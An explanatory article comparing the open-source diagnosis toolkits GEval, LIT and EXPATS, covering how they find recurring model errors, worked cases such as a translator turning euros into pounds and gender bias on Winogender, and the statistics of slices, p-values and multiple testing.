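# Open-source toolkits for diagnosing language models: LIT, GEval and EXPATS

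## What the toolkits are and what they need from a model

GEval, LIT and EXPATS are free toolkits for finding a language-processing model's failure modes, the kinds of input on which it goes wrong in a recurring way, and for working out why they occur. Such a model takes in text and returns an output such as a label, grade, translation or summary. GEval (2019) is a command-line program that searches a model's past results for words that go with low scores. LIT (2020), from Google, is a browser interface in which a user can look through the data, ask for an explanation of one prediction, or edit an input and run the model again. EXPATS (2021) builds models that score texts, such as school essays, and opens them in LIT.

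Developers usually judge a model by one overall score, and a failure mode can go unnoticed for a long time when that score is good. In *GEval*, Graliński, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019) give an example from a 2017 competition in translating German news into English. The University of Edinburgh's system scored 35.12 on BLEU, the usual scale for translation, and a weaker system from the French laboratory LIUM scored 30.10. Yet the Edinburgh system tended to turn euros into pounds. In one sentence, which Graliński's README for *GEval* (2022) reproduces, it translated the first 100,000 euros as £100,000, while the weaker system kept the euros. Only 31 of the reference translations contain the word "euros", too few for the error to change the overall score much. The error would matter a great deal to a company that translates contracts, and it is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it.

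### Some terms

The competition's German sentences and their reference translations form a test set, which developers keep out of training and use to check the finished model. Each example has an input and an expected output, the answer that people have set as correct. The model's answer is the actual output, and a metric is a formula that compares the expected and actual outputs and produces a number.

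Metrics differ with the kind of model. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, and its simplest metric is accuracy, the share of labels it gets right. Accuracy is of little use for a model that writes new text, such as a translation system, because a sentence has many good translations. Graliński found that fewer than 2% of one simple translation system's outputs matched the reference translation exactly, and he remarks that a human translator would also do badly by that measure. BLEU gives credit for partial agreement by counting how many short runs of words the outputs share with the references.

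A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of a model's input and output text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token or a whole text inside the model; texts that the model treats as similar tend to have similar embeddings. A gradient is the rate at which an output, such as the probability of "positive", would change if one number in the embedding changed very slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model, and several explanation methods use them to estimate which tokens mattered to a prediction.

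### Where the tools came from

GEval's basic job is scoring. It belongs to Gonito, a web platform for machine-learning competitions on which contestants hand in a file of answers and GEval compares the file with the correct ones. The debugging functions sit on top of that. Graliński developed them with colleagues at the Warsaw company Applica.ai, Warsaw University of Technology and Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, and the worry behind them was an industrial one. A company replaces its model with a new version, the overall score goes up, and nobody sees that the new version has become worse at something in particular. GEval looks for such losses by ranking words according to how unlikely it is that their link with low scores is an accident. (GEval is not G-Eval, the method that has a language model grade text.)

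Before LIT, Google had released the What-If Tool, which lets users probe classification and regression models from outside. Wexler and Tenney (2020) explain in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* that it left the problems peculiar to language models unsolved. Two groups at Google Research, the Language team and PAIR (People + AI Research), built LIT together. Someone with a new model wants to know which examples it handles badly, why it made a certain prediction, and whether it would behave the same if the text changed in style, verb tense or the gender of a pronoun. The two groups complained that each question tended to require a separate package. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) write in *The Language Interpretability Tool* that switching between tools, or adapting research code, takes days of work. LIT brings the methods into one window, so a user who suspects a pattern from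 one example can immediately check it against the rest of the data.

Hitoshi Manabe of LegalForce in Tokyo and Masato Hagiwara of Octanove Labs in Seattle developed EXPATS for automated text scoring. They use this term for any task in which a model reads a text, sometimes with context such as the essay question, and predicts a quality of it, such as an essay's mark, a passage's reading level or a sentence's grammatical acceptability. Many practitioners still prefer older kinds of model that use hand-made measurements such as text length, because it is easier to see how these models arrive at a mark, which matters in an admission test. Manabe and Hagiwara (2021), in *EXPATS*, wanted to make it easy to try old and new models side by side. General-purpose libraries required a deep knowledge of machine learning, and they considered EASE, the one existing toolkit for text scoring, quite limited.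 With EXPATS, the user writes a short configuration file and trains a model from it with one command. Another command opens the trained model in LIT, which supplies the explanations, so EXPATS relies almost entirely on LIT for finding failures.

### Three levels of access

The tools differ most in how much of the model they need to get at.

GEval never runs the model. It works from plain text files containing the inputs, the expected outputs and the model's actual outputs. Graliński and colleagues call this "no-box" debugging, because even "black-box" suggests that somebody runs the model, though the README uses "black-box" for the same procedure. Graliński diagnosed the Edinburgh translation system from files in the competition's public archive, without a copy of the system. The same method would work for a model that its owner has withdrawn, or one on another company's servers, provided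 that somebody saved its outputs.

GEval is also fast, processing very large datasets in minutes. Graliński and colleagues timed LIME, a popular explanation method that repeatedly removes parts of an input and measures how the output changes. It took about 14 seconds per example on a machine with graphics processors, so a million documents would take more than five months. The comparison is a little unfair because LIME explains single predictions, while GEval looks for patterns over a whole test set. Still, the difference in speed is a good reason to start with recorded outputs when there are millions of them.

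Records alone cannot show how a model would respond to a different input. If no sentence in the test set mentions Swiss francs, GEval cannot show how the model handles them. It also cannot show whether a word associated with failures causes them or merely appears in difficult sentences. To find out, someone has to change the input and run the model again. LIME and LIT both require this ability to query the model. LIT needs at least a small piece of Python code with a `predict()` function that accepts inputs and returns outputs. The model itself can be written in any framework and can run on a remote server. A user can then delete the word "not" from a film review and see whether the model's verdict flips.

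Some methods also need the model's internals, such as its gradients, its embeddings, or its attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In LIT these are optional. A model's developer declares what the model can return in a machine-readable description called a spec, and LIT then shows only the panels that apply. For instance, the map of embeddings appears only if the model returns embeddings. Tenney and colleagues concede that, because LIT works with every framework, methods that manipulate parts of the model directly, such as integrated gradients, take more code in LIT than in tools closely tied to one framework.

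Companies that sell access to current commercial models over the internet normally return text, and sometimes probabilities, but not gradients. Users can still test these models with edited inputs and LIME-style methods, though this takes many paid calls. Gradient-based explanations require a model whose weights the user holds. EXPATS users are in the easiest position because they train the model themselves, but they can't use gradient-based explanations if they choose a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote or average their answers), which has no gradients, instead of a neural network.

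### The projects in 2026

| Tool | Year | Interface | Access needed | Tasks | Licence | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEval | 2019 | Command line | Recorded outputs only | Any task with a metric, including classification, translation and the recognition of names | Apache 2.0 | Last version change found: 18 November 2022 |
| LIT | 2020 | Web browser or notebook | Ability to query the model; internals optional | Classification, regression, labelling of text spans, text generation; also images and tables | Apache 2.0 | 1.3.1, 20 December 2024 |
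| EXPATS | 2021 | Command line, and browser through LIT | Trains the model itself | Essay scoring, readability and other text scoring | Open source; no licence named in the README | None named; users install from the repository |

The years in the table are those of the papers; GEval's code is older, with a first commit in February 2018.

LIT has changed the most since its paper. The L originally stood for "Language". Wang (2022), in *[LIT v0.5 Release] Learning Interpretability Tool* announced version 0.5 on 6 December 2022 and changed the word to "Learning", because the tool now handled images and tables as well as text. Version 0.5 could also handle more data. In 2020 the interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once, while PAIR's release notes for version 0.5 mention better performance on datasets of up to 100,000.

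Version 1.1 extended LIT to generative models and introduced sequence salience, which estimates how much each earlier part of a text influenced the words the model wrote next. Version 1.1.1 widened the support to GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, all models with downloadable weights. Version 1.2 was mostly maintenance, in which the team removed obsolete demonstrations and separated the software that each remaining one needs. Version 1.3, whose files on SourceForge (2024) date from 22 October, made LIT easier to run on Google's cloud service and on other hosts. Version 1.3.1 followed on 20 December 2024, according to the package page for Google's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (2024).

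The package index page *lit-nlp* on Ecosyste.ms still lists version 1.3.1, "almost 2 years" old, as the latest, with 6,641 downloads in the most recent month. That figure probably includes automated installations, so it is a poor measure of how many people use LIT, but the tool is still in use. The README of PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* still describes a research project "under active development by a small team", despite almost two years without a release, and notes that it is not an official Google product. Because of its age, version 1.3.1 requires a version of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, older than 2.0, so users with newer software may have to install LIT in a separate environment.

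GEval seems to have been inactive for longer. The copy of its repository at Adam Mickiewicz University ends with a commit of 22 January 2022. The latest activity that can be dated with confidence is on GitLab, where Graliński (2022) raised the version number on 18 November 2022, though the code may have changed since. Age matters less for GEval than for LIT because GEval is available as a single self-contained program for 64-bit Linux, reads plain tables of text and does not need updates to stay compatible with any machine-learning library.

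The README of Octanove's *EXPATS* explains how to copy the repository, train a model and open it in LIT, but it gives no release number or date, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone still maintains the code. Manabe and Hagiwara wrote EXPATS before version 1.0.1 of LIT removed several of the functions through which models connected to it. Anyone who wants to use EXPATS with LIT may well have to rewrite the connection for the current version or install a version from 2021.

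## Viewing data and outputs by slice

A slice is a subset of a dataset whose examples share a stated property, such as containing the word "not" or having the label "negative". Because the property is explicit, anyone can collect more examples that have it and test the model again. Tenney and colleagues, for instance, checked how well a classifier of film reviews handles negation by searching their test data for "not". They found 56 reviews, and the model had labelled all of them correctly.

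A cluster is a group of examples whose embeddings lie close together. The model represents them similarly, but nobody has yet worked out what they have in common, and it may be nothing a person would recognise. A single bad example is even weaker evidence of a failure mode. One wrong currency in a translation could be a fluke until somebody gathers other sentences that mention euros and finds the same mistake in several of them.

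The word "slice" has a looser meaning in LIT, where it can be any selection a user saves under a name, including a few points circled by hand on a map of embeddings.

### The views and how they work together

| View | What it shows | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Data table | Every example in a row, with search and sorting | Which examples contain a certain word, label or value? |
| Embedding projector | Every example as a point on a map | Which examples does the model treat as similar? |
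| Confusion matrix | Counts of examples for each pair of expected and predicted labels | Which labels does the model mix up? |
| Scalar plot | Every example placed along a line by a number, such as a probability | Which examples have very low or borderline scores? |
| Metrics table | Accuracy, BLEU or another metric for each slice | Does the model do worse on this slice than elsewhere? |
| Dive | Examples sorted into a grid by two features | Do errors gather where two properties meet? |
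| Side-by-side comparison | Two models, or two examples, next to each other | What changes with a new model or an edited input? |

All the views share one selection. For example, if a user clicks the confusion matrix cell for negative reviews that the model labelled positive, the data table highlights those reviews, the metrics table adds scores for them, and the embedding projector shows whether they are close together or scattered. Google PAIR's *UI Guide* calls this group the current selection. One example within it is the primary selection, and single-example views, such as the text editor and the salience maps, show it. The user can move through the rest of the group with arrow buttons.

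The user can save an interesting group as a slice, which the metrics table will then list. LIT can also split a group by a feature of the data. For example, ticking "label" while saving a slice in a two-label task produces one slice for each label. The metrics table has similar tick boxes, so a user can break down a toxicity classifier's accuracy by gender if the dataset records it.

LIT's confusion matrix can compare two models' predictions as well as expected and predicted labels. A user can put an old model's predictions on one axis and a new model's on the other, then click the cells where they disagree. This is one way to find the hidden losses that worried GEval's developers. The user can also pin one example as a reference, and LIT then duplicates the relevant views, showing the pinned example in one copy and the primary selection in the other.

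Most of this works without a live model. Google PAIR's *Components and Features* describes a class called `StaticPredictions`, which looks up saved outputs in a table. Someone with only a file of a commercial model's answers could therefore browse and slice them in LIT. Testing edited inputs and running LIME would still require the live model.

Dive arrived with version 0.5, which Wang announced. It shows each example as a small square in a grid arranged by two properties, such as essay topic across the top and the writer's first language down the side. If users colour the squares by whether the model was right, they can see which combinations it handles badly, even when its results for each property alone look fine. Dive can draw up to 100,000 examples, but PAIR's documentation lists it only in a demonstration that uses penguin measurements, with support in other demonstrations to follow.

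The size of the dataset limits how rare a slice a user can study. If one example in a thousand has some property, a user would find about 10 of them at LIT's original limit of 10,000 examples, and about 100 at version 0.5's limit of 100,000. Tenney and colleagues recommend offline tools such as TensorFlow Model Analysis for larger datasets, though these give only aggregate metrics and don't let users click through to the examples.

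### What the embedding map distorts

An embedding usually has hundreds of numbers. In the smaller standard version of BERT, the Google model that Tenney and colleagues used for the film reviews, it has 768. The projector reduces these to three, and a screen shows only two at a time, so some distances must be distorted. For example, 769 points can all be equally far from one another in 768 dimensions, but at most four can in three dimensions.

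LIT has two methods for reducing embeddings to fewer dimensions, and they distort the data differently. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most and discards the others. Two points can appear much closer together than they are, because the difference between them may lie in a discarded direction, but they can never appear further apart. Overlap on a PCA map is therefore poor evidence of similarity. If the model separates sarcastic reviews from sincere ones along a direction with little overall variation, the map may mix the two.

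UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on a map so that neighbours stay close. It tends to keep small groups together at the expense of the larger layout. The width of the gap between two groups and how tightly packed a group looks both mean little. UMAP can also split a gradual range, such as mild to harsh criticism, into separate groups, and different settings or random starting points can produce different groups.

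A cluster on either map is best treated as a hint. The user can circle it, read its members in the data table and guess what they share. The user then needs to test the guess without relying on the map, by searching for every example with that property, including those far from the cluster, and checking whether the score is still low.

### Gender and occupations in the Winogender data

One example of slicing in the LIT paper concerns coreference, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. If a technician tells a customer that "he could pay with cash", "he" is the customer. A model that links "he" to the technician may be assuming that technicians are men.

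Tenney and colleagues loaded a coreference model into LIT together with Winogender, a test set introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). Winogender covers 60 occupations, with two sentence templates for each. The pronoun refers to the person with the occupation in one template and to somebody else, the participant, in the other. Rudinger and colleagues filled every template with a male, a female and a neutral pronoun. The right answer never depends on the pronoun's gender, and people find the sentences easy. When ten crowd workers checked each sentence, the majority agreed with the intended answer for 718 of 720.

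The dataset includes the percentage of women in each occupation, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a LIT user can use the scalar plot to select the occupations that are less than 25% female. The metrics table then splits this selection by pronoun and by whether the occupation or the participant is the right answer. When the right answer was the occupation, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time.

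This is stronger evidence than most slices provide because the same sentences appear with "he" and with "she", so the gap can't come from one group having harder sentences. Google PAIR's *Gender Bias in Coreference*, an online walk-through of the same case, gives 91% and 37% instead, with an overall accuracy of around 63%. The figures presumably differ because the walk-through uses a different version of the model or data. The overall accuracy doesn't show how differently the model treats the two pronouns.

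The 83% does not show skill, because a model that linked every "he" to the occupation would score 100% on this slice and 0% on the sentences where the participant is the right answer. A user therefore has to look at both halves. Rudinger and colleagues did this for three older systems by grouping the sentences by whether the right answer fitted the occupation's majority gender. With female pronouns, the neural system was 50.8% accurate on sentences that fitted and 36.7% accurate on those that did not. They also counted how often a system changed its answer when only the pronoun changed from male to female. The rule-based system did so in 68% of pairs, the statistical one in 28% and the neural one in 13%. This count measures the effect of gender more directly than accuracy does, since a system that is merely bad at coreference would give the same wrong answer both times.

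*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) found faults in the test set. Of its 120 templates, 89 use pronouns as subjects ("he", "she"), 27 use possessives ("his", "her") and only 4 use objects ("him", "her"). Some pairs of templates also differ before the pronoun, although the design requires them to be identical up to that point. Gautam and colleagues wrote a corrected, larger set with 120 templates of each kind, and all nine systems they tested scored lower on it, by 10 points on average. Object pronouns were the hardest. FLAN-T5-xl, one of the best models, resolved 94.3% of subject pronouns and 81.9% of object pronouns.

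The gap in the LIT case holds despite the uneven mix, because male and female pronouns fill the same templates. But it mostly reflects results for "he" and "she", and a model's bias may differ for "him" and "her". Four templates are too few to check this by slicing the original data. Rudinger and colleagues warn that a good result on Winogender cannot prove that a system is free of gender bias.

### How much a small slice can show

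A score of 37.5% could mean 3 right out of 8 or 300 out of 800. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the difference. For a slice of n examples with a share p correct, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Roughly speaking, these are the true success rates that would be compatible with the observed score. For a hypothetical 3 right out of 8, the interval runs from about 14% to 69%, so the model might be very bad at this kind of input or better than a coin toss. With 30 out of 80 it narrows to between 28% and 48%.

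Tenney and colleagues report the Winogender percentages without the counts. Every template receives every pronoun, so the male and female groups should be the same size. Groups of 8 or 16 could produce 37.5% but not 83%. The smallest size that gives both is 24, with 20 correct answers for male pronouns and 9 for female pronouns. The intervals would then be about 64% to 93% and 21% to 57%, which do not overlap, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance even at the smallest possible size.

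The interval matters for good scores too. The classifier that correctly labelled all 56 reviews containing "not" could still have a true error rate of up to about 6% on such reviews.

The formula also assumes that the user chose the slice before seeing the scores. LIT users usually choose it afterwards, by clicking around until something looks bad. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on every kind of input. It has about a 2.7% chance of getting 3 or fewer right in a given slice of 8. Somebody who looks through 50 separate slices of that size has a 75% chance of finding at least one that bad, even though the model is no weaker there. Automatic searches such as GEval's have the same problem on a much larger scale. The simplest remedy is to write down the property and test the model on new examples that have it. PAIR's guide does not mention confidence intervals in the metrics table, so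 LIT users will probably have to calculate them separately.

### Setting a different threshold for each group

Slices can also help users decide how to use a model. A classifier with two labels normally produces a probability, which a threshold turns into a label. For example, a website might hide any comment whose probability of being toxic is 0.5 or more. LIT lets the user change this threshold for the whole dataset or for each slice separately, and it can calculate the best value from the correct labels.

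The best value depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The user enters a cost ratio, which is 1 by default. A ratio of 2 makes a false positive (hiding a harmless comment) twice as costly as a false negative (leaving up a toxic one), which generally pushes the threshold up. LIT can also suggest thresholds that come as close as possible to one of three standards of fairness:

- Demographic parity requires the model to give the positive label to the same percentage of each group.
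- Equal accuracy requires the same share of correct labels in each group.
- Equal opportunity requires the model to catch the same percentage of the true positives in each group.

These standards can conflict. If a website has 100 comments from each of two groups, and 10 of group A's and 30 of group B's are toxic, a perfect classifier hides exactly those 10 and 30. It meets equal accuracy and equal opportunity but violates demographic parity. To hide 20 from each group, the website would have to hide 10 harmless comments from A and leave up 10 toxic ones from B. Accuracy would still be equal, at 90% in both groups, but this would violate equal opportunity because the site would hide all of A's toxic comments and only two thirds of B's. LIT can show a user the thresholds for each standard but can't determine which standard is right.

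A threshold calculated from a small slice can also be unreliable. If a group has eight examples, one unusual comment can move the calculated optimum a long way, so the user should check the threshold on data not used to calculate it. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the model, so if the model scores harmless comments in some dialect as more toxic than toxic ones, no threshold will separate them.

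### Tracing an error in a summary

Slicing is harder when a model writes text, because its outputs do not fall into a few labels. Tenney and colleagues demonstrate another approach with T5, a Google model, summarising news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

They began with the scalar plot, which placed each summary by its ROUGE score, a measure of how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. They chose one with a middling score and found an error by reading it: the summary wrongly named a former captain as the cricketer Alastair Cook's successor as captain. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get a name wrong, so reading only the low-scoring summaries would miss some errors of this kind.

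Next they opened the view that shows each token's probability. The model had assigned 28.7% to "by" at the point where the false phrase begins. That is high for one token among the tens of thousands in T5's vocabulary, but other continuations together had 71.3%. The word matters because writing "by" more or less committed the model to naming a replacement.

To find out where the phrase came from, Tenney and colleagues used a component grouped with LIT's counterfactual generators. It compares the chosen example's embedding with an index of the training data and retrieves the closest matches. Among the 25 nearest training examples, "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times. They take this to suggest that the training data had strongly biased the model towards the false phrase.

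The evidence for that is weak. The search looks for similar examples, so an article about a cricket captain will bring up other articles about captains, whether or not they contributed to the mistake. The counts also lack a comparison with the neighbours of cricket articles that T5 summarised correctly. If "captain" and "former" are just as common there, they do not explain why T5 failed on this article. The wording could even come from outside the index, since T5 was trained on a huge amount of web text before it was trained on news summaries.

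A direct test would be to remove the 25 examples, retrain the model and see whether the probability of "by" falls more than it does after removing 25 random examples. The comparison is needed because retraining alone can shift a probability slightly. Tenney and colleagues report no such test, and it would be expensive for a large model. The retrieved examples are still useful for suggesting what to try. Someone who suspects the phrase "replaced by" can collect a slice of other articles about people losing a post and check how often the model invents a successor.

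## Searching a test set for words that go with failure

LIT can score any slice of a test set, but the user has to think of the slice first, and few people testing a German-English translation system would think of the word "euros". GEval checks every word in the test set and gives the user a list of those whose examples score worse than chance would easily explain.

### How the search works

The search has five steps:

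1. GEval gives each example an item score. If Z is a metric that normally takes the whole test set, the item score of example i is ζᵢ = Z(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, Ŷᵢ), where X is the input, Y the expected output and Ŷ the actual output. In effect, each example becomes a test set of one. For a classifier, the item score is 1 or 0.
2. It collects each example's features, such as the words in it.
3. It ranks all the examples from the worst item score to the best.
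4. For each feature, it compares the ranks of the examples that have it with the ranks of those that don't, using the Mann-Whitney test. The result is a p-value, the probability that the examples with the feature would rank at least this low if the feature had nothing to do with the scores.
5. It sorts the features by p-value, smallest first, and prints each one with its number of examples and their average score.

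Every feature is marked as coming from the input, the expected output or the actual output, so "though" in a source text and "though" in its translation count as separate features. Users can also turn on bigrams (two words side by side), word shapes (such as a two-digit number or a word in capitals) and pairs. A pair is two features that occur anywhere in the same example, such as "sad" in a tweet whose expected label is "positive".

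For example, suppose a test set has ten examples, and the three that contain a certain word rank 1st, 2nd and 4th from the worst. There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one example with the word and one without it. The test's statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the example with the word did better. Here U = 1, because the 4th-ranked example beat the 3rd. If the word were irrelevant, all 120 ways of placing three examples among ten would be equally likely. Only two of them (1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4) give a U of 1 or less, so p = 2/120, or about 0.017.

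GEval can compute U from the ranks without going through the matches. The three ranks add up to 7, the smallest possible sum for three examples is 6, and U is the difference, 1. In general, U = R − k(k+1)/2, where R is the sum of the ranks and k is the number of examples with the feature. The program can therefore go down the ranked list once, adding each example's rank to a running total for every feature it has, which keeps the search fast even with very many features. For big test sets, statisticians use a bell curve instead of counting arrangements. Its mean is km/2 and its variance is km(k+m+1)/12, where m is the number of examples without the feature. Even with ten examples, the curve gives 0.015, close to the exact answer.

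The p-value depends on how often a feature occurs as well as how badly the model does on the examples that contain it. A word found in only one of ten examples cannot have a p-value below 1/10, even if the model does worst on that example. In a large test set, the top of the list can contain both rare words with a drastic effect and common words with a slight one, and Graliński and colleagues wanted to catch both.

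The GEval paper wrongly describes the Mann-Whitney test as a signed-ranks test for paired observations, which is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Mann-Whitney compares independent groups, as GEval must, because a few hundred tweets containing "though" can't be paired with the thousands that don't contain it. The mistake seems to affect only the description, because the program adds up ranks as the unpaired test requires. The paper also treats all the test's assumptions as met, including independent observations, which is doubtful for many test sets. Sentences from one news article share a subject and a style, so ten bad translations from the same article are weaker evidence than ten from different articles, and the p-value will be too small.

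### Right-or-wrong scores, numbers and pairs of models

When every answer is either right or wrong, a chi-squared test can also find words that go with failure. It compares the number of errors among the examples that contain a given word with the number expected at the average error rate. Graliński and colleagues illustrate the test with a classifier that labels tweets as positive or negative and is right 86% of the time.

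| Word in the tweet | Tweets | Errors | Errors expected at the average rate | Accuracy | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| though | 343 | 89 | 48 | 74.1% | 35.25 | below 0.00001 |
| know | 767 | 148 | 107 | 80.7% | 13.43 | 0.00025 |
| reading | 72 | 15 | 10 | 79.2% | 2.23 | 0.14 |

Accuracy is lower for "reading" than for "know", but 15 errors instead of 10 could easily be due to chance. "Know" deserves attention first because the test set has far more evidence about it.

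The order of the words matters more than their exact p-values, which are less precise than they look. In a later listing for the same classifier, which uses a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, "know" has a p-value of 0.004, about 16 times the chi-squared value. A one-sided test should give a smaller value here. One possible cause is that the test makes no allowance for ties. Right-or-wrong scores leave almost every example tied with thousands of others, and ignoring those ties makes the p-values too large.

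Features can also be ranked by "expected improvement", which is the average score of the examples without the feature minus the average score of all the examples. It estimates how much the overall score would rise if the problem went away. This ranking can differ from the ranking by p-value. "Though" and "know" each come with about 41 more errors than expected, so fixing either would help about equally, but "though" has a much smaller p-value because its extra errors come from fewer than half as many tweets. Both figures are useful for deciding what to fix first.

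Graliński and colleagues prefer p-values partly because they also work for numerical features such as sentence length, for which GEval uses Kendall's tau. To test whether longer sentences are harder to translate, one checks, for every pair of sentences, whether the longer one has the lower score. Tau is the number of pairs where it does minus the number where it doesn't, all divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a small adjustment). When the feature is the presence or absence of a word, this test is equivalent to Mann-Whitney, so GEval can list lengths and words together.

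To compare two models, GEval subtracts one model's item score from the other's for each example and runs the same search on the differences. The top-ranked words are those that go with a loss, or an unusually small gain, from switching models.

### What the searches found

| System | Feature | Examples | Result | p | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple German-English translator | Double quotation mark in the reference | 346 | 0.278 GLEU, against 0.305 overall | 0.000009 | Processing |
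| Same translator | "castle" in the reference | 23 | 0.202 GLEU | 0.00006 | Model, and perhaps the test set |
| Edinburgh's translator compared with LIUM's | "euros" in the reference | 31 | Edinburgh 0.065 GLEU behind | 0.00001 | Model |
| Tweet classifier | "though" in the tweet | 343 | 74% accuracy, against 86% overall | 0.00004 | Mostly the model |
| FLAIR, which finds names in text | "DIVISION" in the sentence | 35 | F1 of 0.495, against about 0.93 overall | below 0.001 | Model |
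| FLAIR | "Pope" in the sentence | 4 | F1 of 0.748 | 0.003 | Annotation |

GLEU is a variant of BLEU that works better on single sentences. F1 combines two measures, what share of the names a system marks are correct and what share of the true names it finds.

The clearest success involved missing quotation marks. Graliński and colleagues ran GEval on a basic neural translator, and the worst feature was a double quotation mark in the expected output. The second worst was a pair of single quotation marks in the actual output. Together, these showed that a step after translation was writing two single marks instead of one double mark. Each affected sentence lost only a little of its score, so reading the worst translations would not have revealed the bug. Fixing it raised BLEU from 0.27358 to 0.27932, over half a point on the usual scale of 0 to 100, without any change to the model.

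"Castle" came third on the same list. The translator handled German compound words containing *Burg* ("castle") badly, turning *Wasserburg*, a moated castle, into a "watershed" and *Burgvereine*, castle clubs, into "Burgundy clubs". These are real mistakes by the model, but three of the five worst sentences are about castle clubs, apparently those of one town, Wolfratshausen. Graliński asks whether a test set should contain so many sentences with *Burgverein*. A single local news story may have pushed the word up the list.

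The comparison of the Edinburgh and LIUM systems shows why ranking words can work better than ranking sentences. When GEval lists the sentences on which Edinburgh lost most to LIUM, at least six of the top ten are acceptable translations that differ from the reference only in wording or capital letters, such as "Here's an overview" for "Here is an overview". The sentence with £100,000 is third and would be easy to dismiss as a fluke among these false alarms. In the list of words, however, "euros" is first and the German "Euro" second. Graliński and colleagues suggest correcting the currency after translation, though the correction would need to check the German text to avoid changing prices that really are in pounds.

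The word "be" is also on that list, although Edinburgh scored 0.021 higher than LIUM on sentences containing it. It is presumably there because Edinburgh's lead was smaller on those sentences than on others. Users who want only the words on which a system actually scored lower can look for a negative average difference.

For the tweet classifier, the pairs were more informative than the single words. Accuracy was 71% on positive tweets containing "not", 38% on the 13 positive tweets containing "sad" and 63% on negative tweets containing "haha". The model seems to rely too much on the mood of individual words, a problem illustrated by the positive tweet "Don't hate physics. it is lovely." However, some of this effect comes from how the pairs work. "Sad" normally signals a negative tweet, so any model that makes sensible use of the word will do badly on the exceptions, and pairing "sad" with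 the expected label "positive" selects exactly those exceptions. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since the dataset's creators took them from emoticons, and people add smileys to complaints.

Graliński and colleagues tested FLAIR on CoNLL 2003, a standard collection of news text in which annotators have marked people, places, organisations and miscellaneous names. FLAIR struggled with text in capitals. In sentences with a capitalised word where it marked the first two words as a miscellaneous name, F1 was 0.100. It also confused places with organisations and misjudged where names end. In a sentence about talks between the New Zealand parties NZ First and National, it marked "NZ First and National" as one organisation, and it took "German Santa" for a single miscellaneous name. It lost points on "Pope" because it followed what it had learned from the training data, where the annotators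 had treated titles differently than in the test data. Two of GEval's developers continued this work in Stanisławek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019), *Named Entity Recognition - Is There a Glass Ceiling?*, which compares the errors of FLAIR and four other kinds of model and proposes ways to improve the annotation.

### What one retraining run can show

Graliński and colleagues also tried to fix the tweet classifier's weakness on tweets containing "though". Trained on half of the training set (774,998 tweets), the classifier reached 85.558% accuracy. Adding 18,009 tweets with "though" gave 85.704%, while adding the same number of random tweets gave 85.383%. They present the result with the "though" tweets as an improvement.

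The random tweets are a useful control, but they also undermine the gain from the "though" tweets. More tweets of the same kind should help a little or make no difference, yet accuracy fell by 0.175 points, most likely because of randomness in training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. The "though" tweets raised accuracy by 0.146 points, less than this apparently accidental fall. In a validation set of 15,000 tweets, that gain would amount to 22 tweets. According to a later README from Gonito, the score also changed slightly when Graliński retrained another tweet classifier with a different random seed, which he did not find surprising.

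Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the extra data helped with "though". Removing all 41 of the excess errors on that word would have raised accuracy on the 15,000 tweets by only 0.27 points, but it would have raised accuracy on the tweets that contain "though" from 74% to about 86%. A better experiment would train each version several times and report accuracy on those tweets separately, along with overall accuracy to check that nothing else had got worse.

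There is stronger evidence of this kind for a later tool, PREMISE. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, took a name-recognition model trained on CoNLL 2003 and tested it on OntoNotes, a more varied collection, where its F1 dropped from 0.93 to 0.61. PREMISE found word patterns that went with the errors. The researchers picked five training sentences for each of the 50 strongest patterns, trained the model further on them, and repeated this 20 times with different random choices. F1 averaged 0.67, against 0.62 with sentences picked at random. The standard errors were 0.003 and 0.005, so a gap of 0.05 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

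### Testing thousands of words at once

If a test set has 10,000 features unrelated to the model's errors, about ten will have p-values below 0.001 by chance. Testing pairs of features makes this much worse, because 10,000 features can form almost 50 million pairs, although most never occur. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. GEval doesn't apply it. Graliński and colleagues say they use p-values only to decide which features to look at first, and the correction would not change the order.

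This is a good answer for the search itself, and the paper's own cases support it. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features would raise the p-value of the double quotation mark to 0.09 and that of "euros" to 0.11. Both would exceed the usual limit of 0.05, although both faults were real. A false alarm takes a developer a few minutes to check, whereas an unnoticed bug can stay in the product for years.

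Uncorrected p-values are not a good basis for reporting the list as a set of findings. The paper's abstract describes features whose effect "cannot be ascribed to chance", which these p-values cannot establish. The ten worst features of the basic translator all had p-values below 0.0008, but among 10,000 irrelevant features common enough to reach such values, about eight would do so by chance. The evidence that the quotation marks mattered came from the repair.

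In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested 34 properties of questions about long documents to see which were associated with wrong answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In the half of the data they tested first, questions with a high density of names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than other questions (p = 0.008). Correcting for the 34 tests raised the p-value to 0.28, and the gap shrank to 5 points in the other half of the data.

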